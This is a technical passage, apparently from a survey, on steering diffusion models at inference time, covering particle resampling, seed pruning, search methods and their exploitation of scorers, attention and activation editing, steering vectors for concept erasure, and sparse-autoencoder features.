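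Their adaptive temperature therefore gives early scores less influence by raising the strength steadily from zero to $\lambda$ over the run. In the example with four runs, the full strength of $\lambda=10$ would give D a probability of 99% per draw. A third of the way through, the adaptive strength is 3.3 and D's probability is 80%, so a run with a misleadingly low score has a better chance of surviving. The strength reaches $\lambda$ by the end, so with the difference potential the weights still multiply to $\exp(\lambda r)$.

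With this change, GenEval scores for the difference potential rose on all four models, by 0.6 to 7.1 points. Su and colleagues also tried a funnel, which starts with 12 particles and shrinks to 10, 6 and then 4, using the same total computation as eight complete runs. The funnel alone raised the score on two models and lowered it on the other two, by less than a point each time. The two changes together beat best-of-8 on all four models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. GenEval has 553 prompts, so with one image per prompt each score has a standard error of about 2 points, which is too large for the gain on any one model to be convincing by itself.

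### Populations that share one ancestor

Repeated resampling reduces variety even when the scores contain no information. If four particles have equal weights, each has a $(3/4)^4=32\%$ chance of not being drawn in a given resampling. After five resamplings, a given pair of particles has a 76% chance of descending from the same copy of one earlier run. More unequal weights speed this up. In the example with $\lambda=10$, a single resampling leaves four copies of D 97% of the time.

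Singhal and colleagues measured variety as the average difference between the CLIP vectors of four images. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, steering with a strength of $\lambda=10$ reduced variety from 0.295 to 0.106, while the particles' average GenEval score rose from 51.0% to 57.8%. With $\lambda=2$, variety was 0.221 and the average score was 55.9%. The lower strength kept three-quarters of the variety and most of the improvement in score.

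More checkpoints can even make the distribution less accurate. In *Stein Guidance without Gradients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) constructed an example in which the error grows in proportion to $n/N$, where $n$ is the number of resampling steps and $N$ the number of particles. Doubling the checkpoints therefore requires twice as many particles for the same accuracy. The error grows because each resampling adds random deviations, and particles with shared ancestors have these in common. The example is a simple random walk with resampling at every step, so the size of the error may be different in an image model.

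A common precaution is to resample only when the weights are very uneven. The effective number of particles is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ are the probabilities. For the four runs with $\lambda=2$ it is 2.25, so a rule that resamples only below $k/2=2$ would keep all four and carry their weights forward to the next checkpoint.

### Starting with more seeds

Progressive seed pruning drops weak runs without copying strong ones. Guimarães and Perona start eight runs, then keep the best four after a quarter of the steps and the best two after half. The total compute equals $8\times\tfrac14+4\times\tfrac14+2\times\tfrac12=4$ complete runs. The result is as good as best-of-8, which takes twice the compute, unless pruning removes the seed that would have given the best output.

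They compared eight search methods at this budget, all with ImageReward as the scorer. For the main methods, three people judged whether each of 553 images per method and model matched its prompt, and the majority vote decided. DSearch in the table is a tree search that branches from promising partial runs.

| Model | Measure | One image | Best-of-4 | Feynman-Kac steering | DSearch | Seed pruning |
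|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GenEval | 43.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 50.6% | 57.4% |
| | People | 43.1% | 59.4% | 56.9% | 51.4% | 62.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | GenEval | 52.9% | 62.9% | 62.7% | 58.9% | 64.5% |
| | People | 53.1% | 68.2% | 67.6% | 64.9% | 71.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | GenEval | 71.3% | 74.7% | 74.2% | 70.4% | 74.7% |
| | People | 78.7% | 83.1% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 84.1% |

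Pruning beat best-of-4 by about 3 points in the human ratings of the two older models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the two methods tied on GenEval and differed by one point in the human ratings, which is within sampling error. That model already gets most of these prompts right, so a search has fewer errors to correct.

Decoding and scoring the intermediate images adds some time. With Stable Diffusion XL on an H200 processor, pruning took 13.7 seconds, compared with 12.5 for best-of-4 and 23.9 for best-of-8. Peak memory was 13.3 GiB, compared with 8.3 GiB for best-of-4. Guimarães and Perona attribute the extra memory to Stable Diffusion XL's relatively large autoencoder. The increase was proportionally much smaller on the other two models.

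Pruning also works with deterministic samplers. Feynman-Kac steering needs a sampler that adds noise, since two copies of a state would otherwise produce the same image, and Guimarães and Perona found that a lot of added noise can noticeably reduce the quality of Stable Diffusion 3.5's images. With deterministic runs, one can also compare pruning schedules without generating new images for each one, by saving the scores of many complete runs and calculating what each schedule would have kept. Guimarães and Perona searched over schedules and found little or no improvement on the default.

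The same procedure can choose between a language model's rewrites of a prompt. With the seed fixed, pruning scored 60.4% on Stable Diffusion XL, compared with 59.8% for best-of-4. Pruning should help less with fine detail, which forms late in denoising and is hard to judge from early scores.

### Searching through branching runs

If the sampler adds noise at every step, each draw leads to a different next state, and the possible runs form a tree. Beam search keeps a few promising states at each level. Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, proposed a local search over the noise at every step. It tries four candidates in each of 20 rounds, scores the clean estimate each would lead to, and moves to the best. About 40% of the candidates are fresh noise, which lets the search leave a poor region, and the rest are close to the current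 best.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised the CLIP score, which was also the reward, from 0.246 for one run to 0.297. Best-of-4 reached 0.267 with a twentieth of the computation. When Guimarães and Perona limited the method to the computation of four runs, it scored 47.8% on GenEval with Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 54.2% for best-of-4. It was also worse than best-of-4 on the two newer models, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 it was worse than a single image. A breadth-first search did much better, scoring 56.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and matching best-of-4 on 3.5.

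Zhu and colleagues use random candidates to imitate gradient guidance. At each step, they create two next states with opposite noise, $+\xi$ and $-\xi$, and choose between them with probabilities proportional to their estimated values. If the value is $\exp(2r)$, where $r$ is the estimated reward, and the two rewards are 0.9 and 1.1, the better state has a 60% chance of being chosen. Over many small steps, these choices move the run, on average, in the direction of the gradient without backpropagation.

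To correct errors in the estimated values, the method generates several complete runs independently. It calculates a weight for each run from the values along the way, then replaces the current run, with weight $R$, with a new one, with weight $R'$, with probability $\min(1,R'/R)$. No run is copied from another, so the runs don't share ancestors. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of complete runs needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the number of steps.

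The image test was small, with 40 two-object prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. ImageReward averaged 0.829 with two candidates per step and 0.349 for Feynman-Kac steering with four particles. But each image required 11 complete runs with two candidates at each of 100 steps, so the two methods used very different amounts of compute. With four candidates per step, the score fell to 0.345, which suggests that differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

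### Going back to undo an error

All of these searches can drop a run that has gone wrong, but one can also take the run back to an earlier stage, as RePaint does when it redraws part of an image. One adds noise to the finished image, up to a chosen level, and denoises from there. A low noise level lets only fine texture change, while a high one lets objects move but preserves less of the image. The concept insertion curves described earlier suggest which level to choose, since the faulty property must still be able to change at that level. Going halfway back in a 40-step run takes 20 more steps. If that fixes the fault 10% of the time, a success takes 200 steps on average. If a new seed succeeds 15% of the time, a success takes 267 steps on average, and the new image also loses the parts of the old one that were right.

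Su and colleagues excluded methods that return to earlier denoising steps from their comparison. These methods are hard to run in parallel, and their gains may partly come from an effect similar to raising the classifier-free guidance weight. A fair test should therefore also compare them with the ordinary sampler using a higher guidance weight and the same number of steps.

Text diffusion models can revise earlier choices by remasking, which turns filled positions back into blanks. Suppose a sentence could end equally well in "New York" or "Los Angeles", and the sampler fills both positions in one step. It draws each word separately, so half the time it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York". A sampler that never remasks has to keep the mistake. With remasking, it can blank "Angeles", run the network again with "New" in place, and get "York". Choosing which words to blank is difficult, because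 a sampler that blanks every improbable word may also remove a correct but unusual name.

A search can also return to a saved state instead of adding noise. Monte Carlo tree search finishes a run, uses the final score to update its estimate of each earlier choice, then goes back and tries another branch. Ramesh and Mardani tested it on a model that generates small ImageNet pictures, with a classifier's probability for the requested class as the reward. Tree search reached 0.967, compared with 0.554 for beam search, which never goes back, and 0.546 for best-of-4. It used 3,888 passes through the network, 27 times as many as beam search and 54 times as many as best-of-4, so the extra computation may explain much of the gain.

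### When search exploits the scorer

A search selects high-scoring images, and an image can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, half of the winning image's advantage in score is error, however many images the search compares.

Searching at every step can amplify the scorer's errors more than best-of-n does, because each step can add a little of whatever the scorer overrates, while best-of-n only chooses among images that ordinary runs produce. In Guimarães and Perona's tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DSearch reached a higher ImageReward than best-of-4 (0.783 against 0.655), but people judged 51.4% of its images correct, compared with 59.4% for best-of-4. The same happened on Stable Diffusion XL. HPS, a second preference score,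 also rated DSearch slightly higher on both models, so checking ImageReward against HPS would not have revealed the problem.

Gradient guidance can also raise the reward without much improving GenEval, a separate test of how well images match their prompts. When Singhal and colleagues guided Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the gradient of ImageReward, the reward rose from 0.187 to 0.668, but GenEval rose only from 44% to 45%. Steering with four particles raised the reward to 0.898 and GenEval to 54%, and took less than half as long.

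Ramesh and Mardani's local search produced an extreme case. With brightness as the reward, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), its ImageNet pictures averaged 0.98. Such pictures must be almost entirely white, whatever class the user requested.

More accurate intermediate scores don't solve this. In Singhal and colleagues' toxicity test, scoring 16 possible completions of each draft instead of four raised the success rate from 53.4% to 64.7% according to the classifier that guided the search, but only from 48.3% to 51.7% according to the separate classifier. Increasing the number of candidates in stages can reveal this gap if each stage records both the guiding score and an independent check, preferably by people. Once only the guiding score is still rising, a larger search mostly finds outputs that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

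## Editing text embeddings, attention and activations

Guidance and search act between passes through the network. A host that can overwrite the network's internal values can also intervene during a pass by editing the text embeddings, attention layers or activations.

### Text embeddings

Before the text encoder runs, a lookup table turns each token into a vector, which has 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.x. Textual inversion, which Gal and colleagues published in 2022, adds a new entry to this table. The user supplies three to five pictures of, say, a particular teapot. An optimiser then looks for the vector $v$ that best helps the frozen model to denoise them:

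$$v^*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_t,t,c(v))\big\|^2,$$

where $c(v)$ is the encoded prompt "a photo of S", with $v$ as the vector for S. The user can then write "S on a beach" like any other prompt. A learned word takes up only a few kilobytes, but 768 numbers usually capture the look of an object better than its exact details, such as lettering. The word also works only with the text encoder that the optimiser used.

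One can also edit the encoder's output vectors, for example by adding the difference between the vectors for "an old man" and "a man" to those of another prompt. Removing a word this way is harder because the encoder has already mixed information between tokens. In CLIP's encoder, each token's vector includes information from earlier tokens, so in "a man with a hat on a horse", the vector for "horse" may still carry information about the hat after one overwrites the vector for "hat".

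Like Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 receives the prompt both as token vectors and as a single summary vector. In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) edit both the summary vector and the text tokens inside the network. In one test on FLUX.1-schnell, they tried to remove the cartoon dog Snoopy. Editing only the summary vector lowered the images' CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.0 to 26.5, while using both edits lowered it to 16.7.

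*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for editing after the text has entered the image network. A small change $\delta$ to the embeddings changes the cross-attention outputs by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of their derivatives. Editing the outputs directly can produce any of these changes, as well as others that no $\delta$ can. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, a prompt has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, while a single cross-attention layer at full resolution outputs 4,096 × 320, or about 1.3 million. Small changes to the embeddings therefore can't move the outputs in most directions. The argument covers only small changes, and it doesn't show that the additional directions lead to better images.

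### Cross-attention maps

The output of a cross-attention layer is $MV$, where $M$ holds each word's attention map over the image and $V$ holds the words' value vectors. Roughly, $M$ determines where each word acts and $V$ determines what it adds there. Prompt-to-Prompt, by Hertz and colleagues, uses this separation to edit an image. The sampler runs the original prompt, "a cat on a sofa", and saves the maps. It then runs "a dog on a sofa" from the same seed, but overwrites the new maps with the saved ones during the first part of the run. A position that had 70% of its attention on "cat" now has 70% on "dog", so the dog appears where the cat was. Copying the maps for more of the run preserves more of the layout but can leave the dog with the outline of a cat.

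The same method can add words by copying only the maps for words that both prompts share, or strengthen a word by multiplying its map. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that it needs a word to act on, so it is poorly suited to removing something the prompt only implies.

Attend-and-Excite, which Chefer and colleagues published in 2023, deals with missing objects. If a prompt asks for a bicycle and a bench but the image has no bench, the map for "bench" is often weak everywhere. For each object $o$, the method takes the highest weight in its map $A_o$ and computes

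$$L=\max_o\big(1-\max_i A_{o,i}\big),$$

where $i$ runs over image positions. If the highest weight is 0.8 for the bicycle and 0.1 for the bench, the loss is 0.9. The sampler moves the compressed image in the direction that lowers $L$, which raises the bench's attention, and then continues denoising. Strictly speaking, this is an intervention on the trajectory, because the method reads the attention maps but changes the state. It needs a gradient through the network, and a high weight doesn't guarantee that a recognisable bench appears.

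### What replaced them in transformers

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 use joint attention, so they have no separate cross-attention maps to copy. One can extract the part of the attention matrix in which image patches attend to text tokens, but each patch divides its attention between the text and all the image patches (4,096 in FLUX.1 for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels). Joint attention also changes the text tokens, so in later blocks the map for "bench" no longer reflects that word alone.

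Trained editing models such as FLUX.1 Kontext, which take the original picture and an instruction as input, now do much of the ordinary image editing that people used Prompt-to-Prompt for. Recent methods that intervene inside a frozen transformer mostly edit the outputs of whole blocks.

Konovalova and colleagues explain why editing a block's output is better than editing the output of its attention layer. Each block adds an update to the values it receives. If adding Snoopy to a prompt changes the incoming text values by 3 and the block's update by 1, correcting only the update leaves a difference of 3, while correcting the block's output removes all 4. They tested both edits on FLUX.1-schnell with a vector for nudity. Editing the attention outputs reduced the number of exposed body parts found by a detector from 612 to 97, with an FID of 34.5 on ordinary captions. Editing the block outputs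 reduced the number to 85, with an FID of 32.3, closer to the original model's 31.6.

### Directions in the U-Net bottleneck

Kwon, Jeong and Uh showed in 2023 that the activations in a U-Net's bottleneck, its smallest layer, contain directions with a consistent meaning. In a model of faces, adding a vector for "smiling" to these activations made different people smile, and a longer vector made the smile stronger. The directions also stayed consistent across denoising steps.

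Kwon and colleagues used the edited network for the clean estimate in each denoising step and the original network for the noise estimate, because changing both cancels most of the edit. In the straight-line notation, the next state, at noise level $s$, is $(1-s)\,\hat x_0+s\,\hat\epsilon$. Suppose an edit raises the clean estimate of some value by 1 at noise level 0.5, and the next level is 0.45. If the noise estimate stays the same, the next state rises by 0.55. If the noise estimate changes too, it falls by 1, which subtracts 0.45 and leaves a rise of 0.10. Most later methods edit the whole prediction.

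Diffusion transformers lack the U-Net's bottleneck, so it is not available for editing. Meaningful directions also exist elsewhere in the network, and a simple method can find them.

### Making a steering vector

A steering vector is a fixed vector that the host adds to activations during generation. The usual recipe compares what the network computes with and without a concept:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a man on a beach, angry" and "a man on a beach". Vary the people, places and styles between pairs.
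2. Run both prompts of each pair from the same seed and save the activations $h^+$ and $h^-$ at the chosen layers.
3. Average the differences over the pairs, and usually over image positions, then scale the result to length 1:

$$s=\frac{\bar h^+-\bar h^-}{\|\bar h^+-\bar h^-\|}.$$

4. During generation, replace $h$ with $h+\alpha s$ to add the concept or $h-\alpha s$ to suppress it.
5. Try several values of $\alpha$ on new prompts. For each one, record how often the concept appears and how much else changes.

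Averaging over 50 independent pairs shrinks the differences that vary from pair to pair to about a seventh of their usual size, while keeping the difference that all pairs share. When Gaintseva and colleagues made vectors for Snoopy in Stable Diffusion 1.4 from different numbers of pairs, results stopped improving at about 50. They used 210 pairs for broader concepts such as nudity. On a V100 processor, one pair took 8 seconds with SDXL-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that runs in four steps or fewer, so 50 pairs took about 7 minutes.

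In their tests on diffusion language models, Zhou and colleagues used two other ways to find a direction besides the average. One uses the weights of a classifier that separates the two groups of activations, and the other uses the direction in which the activations vary most.

Using a fixed direction means assuming that an attribute changes along a straight line as the strength rises. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a learned curve for FLUX.1 instead. Its evaluation compares the steered image with the one the model produces from the same seed when the prompt includes the attribute, which is a useful check for any sweep of $\alpha$.

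### Why the same strength has different effects

With classifier-free guidance, the host can add the vector to the pass with the prompt, the pass without it, or both. If the vector changes the velocity by $d$ in each pass it is added to, the guided prediction at guidance weight $w$ changes as follows.

| Vector added to | Change in the guided prediction | At $w=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| The prompted pass only | $w\,d$ | $5d$ |
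| The unprompted pass only | $-(w-1)\,d$ | $-4d$ |
| Both passes | $d$ | $d$ |

A vector can therefore have five times the expected effect, or the opposite effect, depending on which pass it is applied to. Meral and colleagues fit separate vectors for the two passes and for groups of steps. A model that runs without guidance, such as FLUX.1-schnell, has only one pass and no amplification.

The edit also accumulates over the run. If the network ignored the changed state, a constant change $d$ in every velocity would move the finished image by $-d$, however many steps the sampler takes, because the step sizes add up to 1. But the network responds to each new state. Given a faint outline of glasses, it can draw clearer ones at the next step or remove the outline as noise. Suppose every step adds one unit of change. After 20 steps, the total is 20 units if the network leaves the existing change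 alone, 33 if it enlarges that change by 5% at each step, and 13 if it shrinks it by 5% at each step.

Editing several blocks has a similar effect, because activations carry over from one block to the next. Suppose the average difference between the two groups of prompts is 3 after one block and 4 after the next. Adding 3 after the first block carries about 3 into the second, so adding another 4 there gives a total shift of about 7 instead of 4. These interactions are hard to calculate in a real network, so one has to sweep $\alpha$ again after changing which layers are edited, the number of steps or the guidance weight.

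### Erasing concepts with CASteer and SHIFT

Subtracting the same amount everywhere is a poor way to erase a concept. It does too little where the concept is strong and disturbs places where it is absent. CASteer instead measures how much of the concept each image position contains, as the dot product between the vector and the cross-attention output, and subtracts in proportion:

$$h'=h-\beta\,\max(\langle s,h\rangle,0)\,s.$$

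If a position has a value of 3 along $s$, then $\beta=1$ brings it to 0 and $\beta=2$ brings it to −3. Gaintseva and colleagues use $\beta=2$, which preserves the length of the activation. The maximum in the formula, which they call clipping, leaves negative values unchanged. Without clipping, $\beta=2$ would turn a value of −2 into +2 and add the concept.

Proportional subtraction worked much better than subtracting a constant amount. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Snoopy prompts had a CLIP score for Snoopy of 78.5 without steering, 72.7 with constant subtraction and 45.8 with proportional subtraction. Gaintseva and colleagues report these scores on a different scale from Konovalova and colleagues. With a nudity vector, the same constant strength raised FID on ordinary captions from 14 to 55, while proportional subtraction gave an FID of 13.

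SHIFT adapts the method to FLUX.1, where it edits text tokens and so can't measure the concept at each image position. It instead sets the edit's strength from two signals, the similarity between the prompt and the concept and a small classifier's estimated probability $p$ that the concept is still present in the text activations. The classifier's signal is essentially the odds $p/(1-p)$, up to a cap, so it is 1 at $p=0.5$ and 9 at $p=0.9$.

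Both papers used I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The table gives the number of exposed body parts that a detector found after steering against nudity. The last column gives the share of images that a second detector flagged after steering against seven kinds of inappropriate content at once.

| Method and model | Exposed body parts | Images flagged as inappropriate |
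|---|---|---|
| CASteer, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 → 7 | 48.9% → 25.6% |
| CASteer, Stable Diffusion XL | 282 → 26 | 42.0% → 26.6% |
| CASteer, SANA | 91 → 2 | 46.1% → 30.5% |
| SHIFT, FLUX.1-schnell | 612 → 105 | 40.6% → 14.0% |

SANA is a diffusion transformer that still uses cross-attention. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the best method other than CASteer left 18 detections, and several that change the weights left more than 100. On FLUX.1-schnell, the best fine-tuned model left 342. But more than half of the original 646 detections were feet, bellies and armpits, so the count overstates how much explicit content there was to remove. Steering against all seven kinds of content was much less complete, and CASteer still left more than a quarter of the images flagged on every model.

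CASteer also worked on prompts that did not name the concept, such as "a mouse from Disneyland". People compared its images for such prompts with those from SPM, an erasure method that trains a small adapter. In 84% of 185 comparisons they found less of Mickey Mouse in the CASteer image, and in 2% they found less in the SPM image. In the rest, both methods had removed him completely.

CASteer erased Snoopy more thoroughly than SPM but preserved similar characters less well. People still saw Snoopy in 3.3% of CASteer images and 44.4% of SPM images. When they ranked images of Mickey by how much of him remained after Snoopy was erased, SPM had an average rank of 1.05 and CASteer 2.22, where 1 is best.

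Steering only some of the layers can reduce such side effects. Stable Diffusion XL has 70 cross-attention layers, and the last 36 are in the half of the U-Net that enlarges the image again. Steering only those 36 still removed Van Gogh's style, and it changed images in other artists' styles by an average of 0.12 on a scale of perceptual difference, compared with 0.19 when all layers were steered. It wasn't enough to remove Snoopy, whose CLIP score fell from 74.3 to 57.2, compared with 48.7 when all layers were steered. Steering any single layer had almost no effect.

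An activation edit can sometimes be built into the model's weights. Without clipping, CASteer multiplies each activation by the matrix $I-\beta ss^\top$. The last operation in each cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion XL and SANA is also a matrix multiplication, so Gaintseva and colleagues can combine the two matrices in advance if they use the same vector $s$ at every denoising step. The edit then adds no time to generation, and anyone who downloads the modified weights gets it too.

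### DreamReader

Such experiments need code that finds the right layer, saves its values and overwrites them at chosen steps. DreamReader, a toolkit by Prakash and colleagues, provides this code through configuration files, with separate workflows for locating important components, steering, sparse autoencoders, and mapping activations from one model to another. It records the model version, seeds, layers and strengths of each run so others can repeat it. At its release, it did not yet support FLUX-type models.

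The toolkit also brings over LoReFT, a method from language models that learns an edit instead of averaging one. With frozen weights, it trains small matrices $R$ and $W$ and a vector $b$, and computes

$$h'=h+R^\top(Wh+b-Rh).$$

The rows of $R$ define a few directions in activation space. LoReFT replaces the activation's values along those directions with learned ones and leaves the rest unchanged. The edit can therefore depend on the activation, whereas a steering vector is the same for every input.

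Prakash and colleagues trained the edit on about 1,000 pairs of prompts to add spectacles to images in SDXL-Turbo. Results varied across a handful of test prompts. For the lion Simba, editing the layers that shrink the image worked. For the film pirate Jack Sparrow, editing the layers that enlarge it worked best, but the score for how well the image matched its original prompt fell from 0.32 to 0.25. These tests show that the edit can work, but there are too few to show how often it does.

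### Describing activations in words

A steering vector serves one purpose, such as making a face look angrier. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model, which they call an activation oracle, to answer open-ended questions about an image while it is still being generated.

Yamamoto and colleagues record the activations of the 1,024 image patches at one block during a run of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A small network compresses these into 64 vectors, which enter Llama-3.1-8B in place of ordinary word vectors, followed by a question such as "What color is the hat?" The training data contained about 2.5 million questions and answers drawn from 500,000 generated images. They trained a separate oracle of this kind for each of three denoising steps, and each took about nine days to train on an A100 processor.

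The earliest oracle reads step 6 of 28, at a noise level of about 0.91, when the estimate of the clean image is still blurry. The table shows how often it correctly described details of the final image that the prompt did not specify.

| What answers the question at step 6 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The oracle, without activations | 35.9% |
| The oracle, with activations from another image | 37.5% |
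| A vision-language model looking at the clean estimate | 43.5% |
| The oracle, with the right activations | 66.6% |

The activations therefore contain details that are hard to see in a preview. On questions about the prompt, the oracle scored only 55%, while a language model that read the prompt scored 80–90%. The oracle is useful for finding out what the model adds to the prompt. A second automatic judge agreed with the first on at least 90% of answers, but the researchers did not check either judge against human judgments.

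At step 6, the oracle could already answer questions about arrangement, lighting and viewpoint well. Its answers about textures, clothing and exact types of object improved most in later steps. The oracle may answer wrongly because it can't read a detail, even if the network has already determined it.

To steer with the oracle, Yamamoto and colleagues choose a question, a wanted answer and an unwanted one, such as "Pencil" and "Photography" for the medium of an image. They then train a LoRA on the image model until the oracle, given the model's activations at step 6, assigns the wanted answer a higher probability. The method therefore changes the weights and uses the activations only as the target. Training takes about 18 minutes per attribute.

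The next table compares it with two other ways of training a LoRA: the same procedure with a vision-language model applied to the clean estimate, and Concept Sliders, which learns from a pair of contrasting phrases. Each figure is the average success rate over eight attributes, measured at the best strength that keeps the average image change below a limit.

| Limit on the change in the image | Oracle | Concept Sliders | Vision-language model |
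|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40.6% | 16.8% | 16.4% |
| 0.4 | 67.6% | 56.6% | 27.3% |
| 0.5 | 81.2% | 75.8% | 31.2% |

The oracle's advantage is largest when the image has to stay close to the original. With 32 prompts per attribute, its lead over Concept Sliders at the loosest limit could be due to chance. The researchers chose the strengths using the same prompts they evaluated on, which makes all three methods look somewhat better than they would on new prompts.

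The oracle can also help find where to intervene. Yamamoto and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door. They used gradients through the oracle to rank 1,375 components of the network, mostly attention heads, by their effect on its answer. They copied the outputs of the highest-ranked components from one run into the other, much as Prompt-to-Prompt copies attention maps. Copying 4 components switched the attribute in 56% of cases and copying 32 switched it in 86%, compared with 8% and 13% for the same numbers of random components. These figures are rough because there were only 16 pairs for each of five attributes. The edit works in a transformer and leaves the weights frozen.

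### Typical failures

A steering vector captures everything that differs on average between the two groups of activations, including attributes that the model associates with the concept. To look for these attributes, Gaintseva and colleagues gave the model the placeholder prompt "X" and replaced its cross-attention outputs with the steering vectors, so that the image showed only what the vectors contained. Vectors for "hat" produced only women wearing hats. The prompt pairs included "a girl with a hat" and "a girl", so the subtraction should have removed the girl, but evidently it only did so partially.

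If the hat vector has a component of 0.4 along a direction for "woman", steering with $\alpha=5$ also moves the activation 2 units in that direction. Subtracting that component from the vector removes the overlap, provided that a single direction describes the attribute well. More varied prompt pairs may prevent part of the problem, because with only one pair, as in one of DreamReader's demonstrations, every difference between the two runs ends up in the vector.

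Raising the steering strength removes more of the concept but also changes more of everything else. Konovalova and colleagues tested a range of strengths for their Snoopy vector on FLUX.1-schnell, with the check for relevance to the prompt switched off. FID here compares steered images with the original model's images for the same prompts, so it measures how much steering changed the images.

| Strength | CLIP score for Snoopy | Change in images of Mickey (FID) | Change in images of a legislator (FID) |
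|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5 | 25.0 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 39.2 | 30.1 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 51.7 | 40.4 |
| 25 | 16.7 | 62.3 | 50.1 |

Even images of legislators, which have nothing to do with Snoopy, changed considerably. Small objects were harder to remove. In another test, people found glasses in 93% of the original images and in 52% of those edited at the highest strength, where FID had reached 104.

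How strongly a model can be steered before its images degrade also depends on the model. When Gaintseva and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 2 to 4 without clipping, FID on ordinary captions rose from 13 to 51 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but stayed at about 13.5 on Stable Diffusion XL.

Vectors transfer only between closely related models. Vectors made on FLUX.1-schnell worked almost as well on FLUX.1-dev as vectors made on FLUX.1-dev itself, leaving 156 exposed body parts instead of 152. Both CASteer and SHIFT can therefore make vectors on a fast, distilled model and use them on the slower one. Prakash and colleagues trained a small network to translate activations between a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its base model, but demonstrated it on only a few images. Different architectures usually have layers of different widths, and even if the widths matched, the individual numbers in a vector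 wouldn't have the same meaning.

One then has to make new vectors, which takes minutes, and find a suitable layer again. Gaintseva and colleagues got badly distorted images when they steered outside the cross-attention layers. In FLUX.1, however, which has no cross-attention, block outputs were the better place to steer.

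## Using sparse features to detect and change concepts

A steering vector for "hat" can add a woman along with the hat. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rewrite an activation as a few features from a large dictionary. They are meant to separate such concepts in advance, ideally with one feature for hats and another for women. One can then find the feature for a concept, check which images it responds to, and turn it down.

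### Training the dictionary

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained SAEs on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. At the cross-attention blocks they chose, the network has a vector $x$ of 1,280 numbers for each of 16 × 16 image positions, or patches. The encoder turns this vector into a sparse code $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the vector from the code:

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b.$$

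TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Suppose a dictionary has four features, the encoder computes 0.1, 2.0, 0.4 and 1.5, and $k=2$. The code is then (0, 2.0, 0, 1.5), and the decoder returns the sum of 2 times the second direction, 1.5 times the fourth direction and the constant $b$. Real dictionaries have thousands of features, with perhaps a few dozen active at once.

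Training adjusts the matrices and $b$ to minimise

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\alpha\,L_{\text{aux}}.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second trains features that have stopped becoming active to reconstruct what the active features missed, which gives the inactive features a training signal again. The loss does not specify which concepts the features should represent, so a "cat" feature appears only if it helps to reconstruct many activations. The dictionary may instead represent cats with several features.

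Cywiński and Deja collected activations from 81,600 prompts over 50 denoising steps. With 256 patches per step, that is about a billion vectors per block, or 2.7 terabytes at two bytes per number. The prompts covered all the objects and styles that the researchers later tried to erase. The method could also erase some concepts missing from the SAE's training data, but less accurately.

### Matching features to a concept

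To find the features for a concept $c$, one can compare their average activity with and without it. Let $\mu_i(c)$ be feature $i$'s average value on images that contain the concept, and $\mu_i(\neg c)$ its average on other images. Cywiński and Deja compute, separately for each denoising step,

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(c)}-\frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(\neg c)}.$$

If a feature supplies 10% of all activity on cat images and 1% on other images, its score is 0.09. A feature that supplies 15% on both scores 0, even though it is more active on cat images than the first feature.

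Using an average of only 1.9 selected features per object, a simple classifier could identify the object at most denoising steps, even in the passes that don't receive the prompt, so the features reflect the image and not just the text. The features selected for butterflies were also active on the butterfly itself in pictures of different styles. But equally small sets of randomly chosen features also did better than chance, so classification accuracy alone doesn't show that a feature is specific to its concept.

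The number of features that must be suppressed to remove a concept varies between concepts. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that suppressing a single feature in SDXL-Turbo removed nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active features for "church" left the church in the image.

Supervised training can concentrate a concept in one feature. SAEmnesia adds a loss that ties each labelled concept to a single feature. Guided sparse autoencoders (G-SAEs), which Cassano and colleagues adapted from language models, also train with concept labels. Both methods need someone to name the concepts before training, whereas researchers can search an ordinary SAE for new concepts afterwards.

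### The case for control by features

SAeUron erases a concept by giving its features negative values. If a selected feature is more active than its average over the whole validation set, the method replaces its value $z_i$ with

$$z_i'=\gamma\,\mu_i(c)\,z_i,\qquad \gamma<0.$$

The decoder then turns the edited code back into an activation, and generation continues. Setting $\gamma=-1$ always worked well enough for styles, but $\gamma$ had to be tuned separately for each object.

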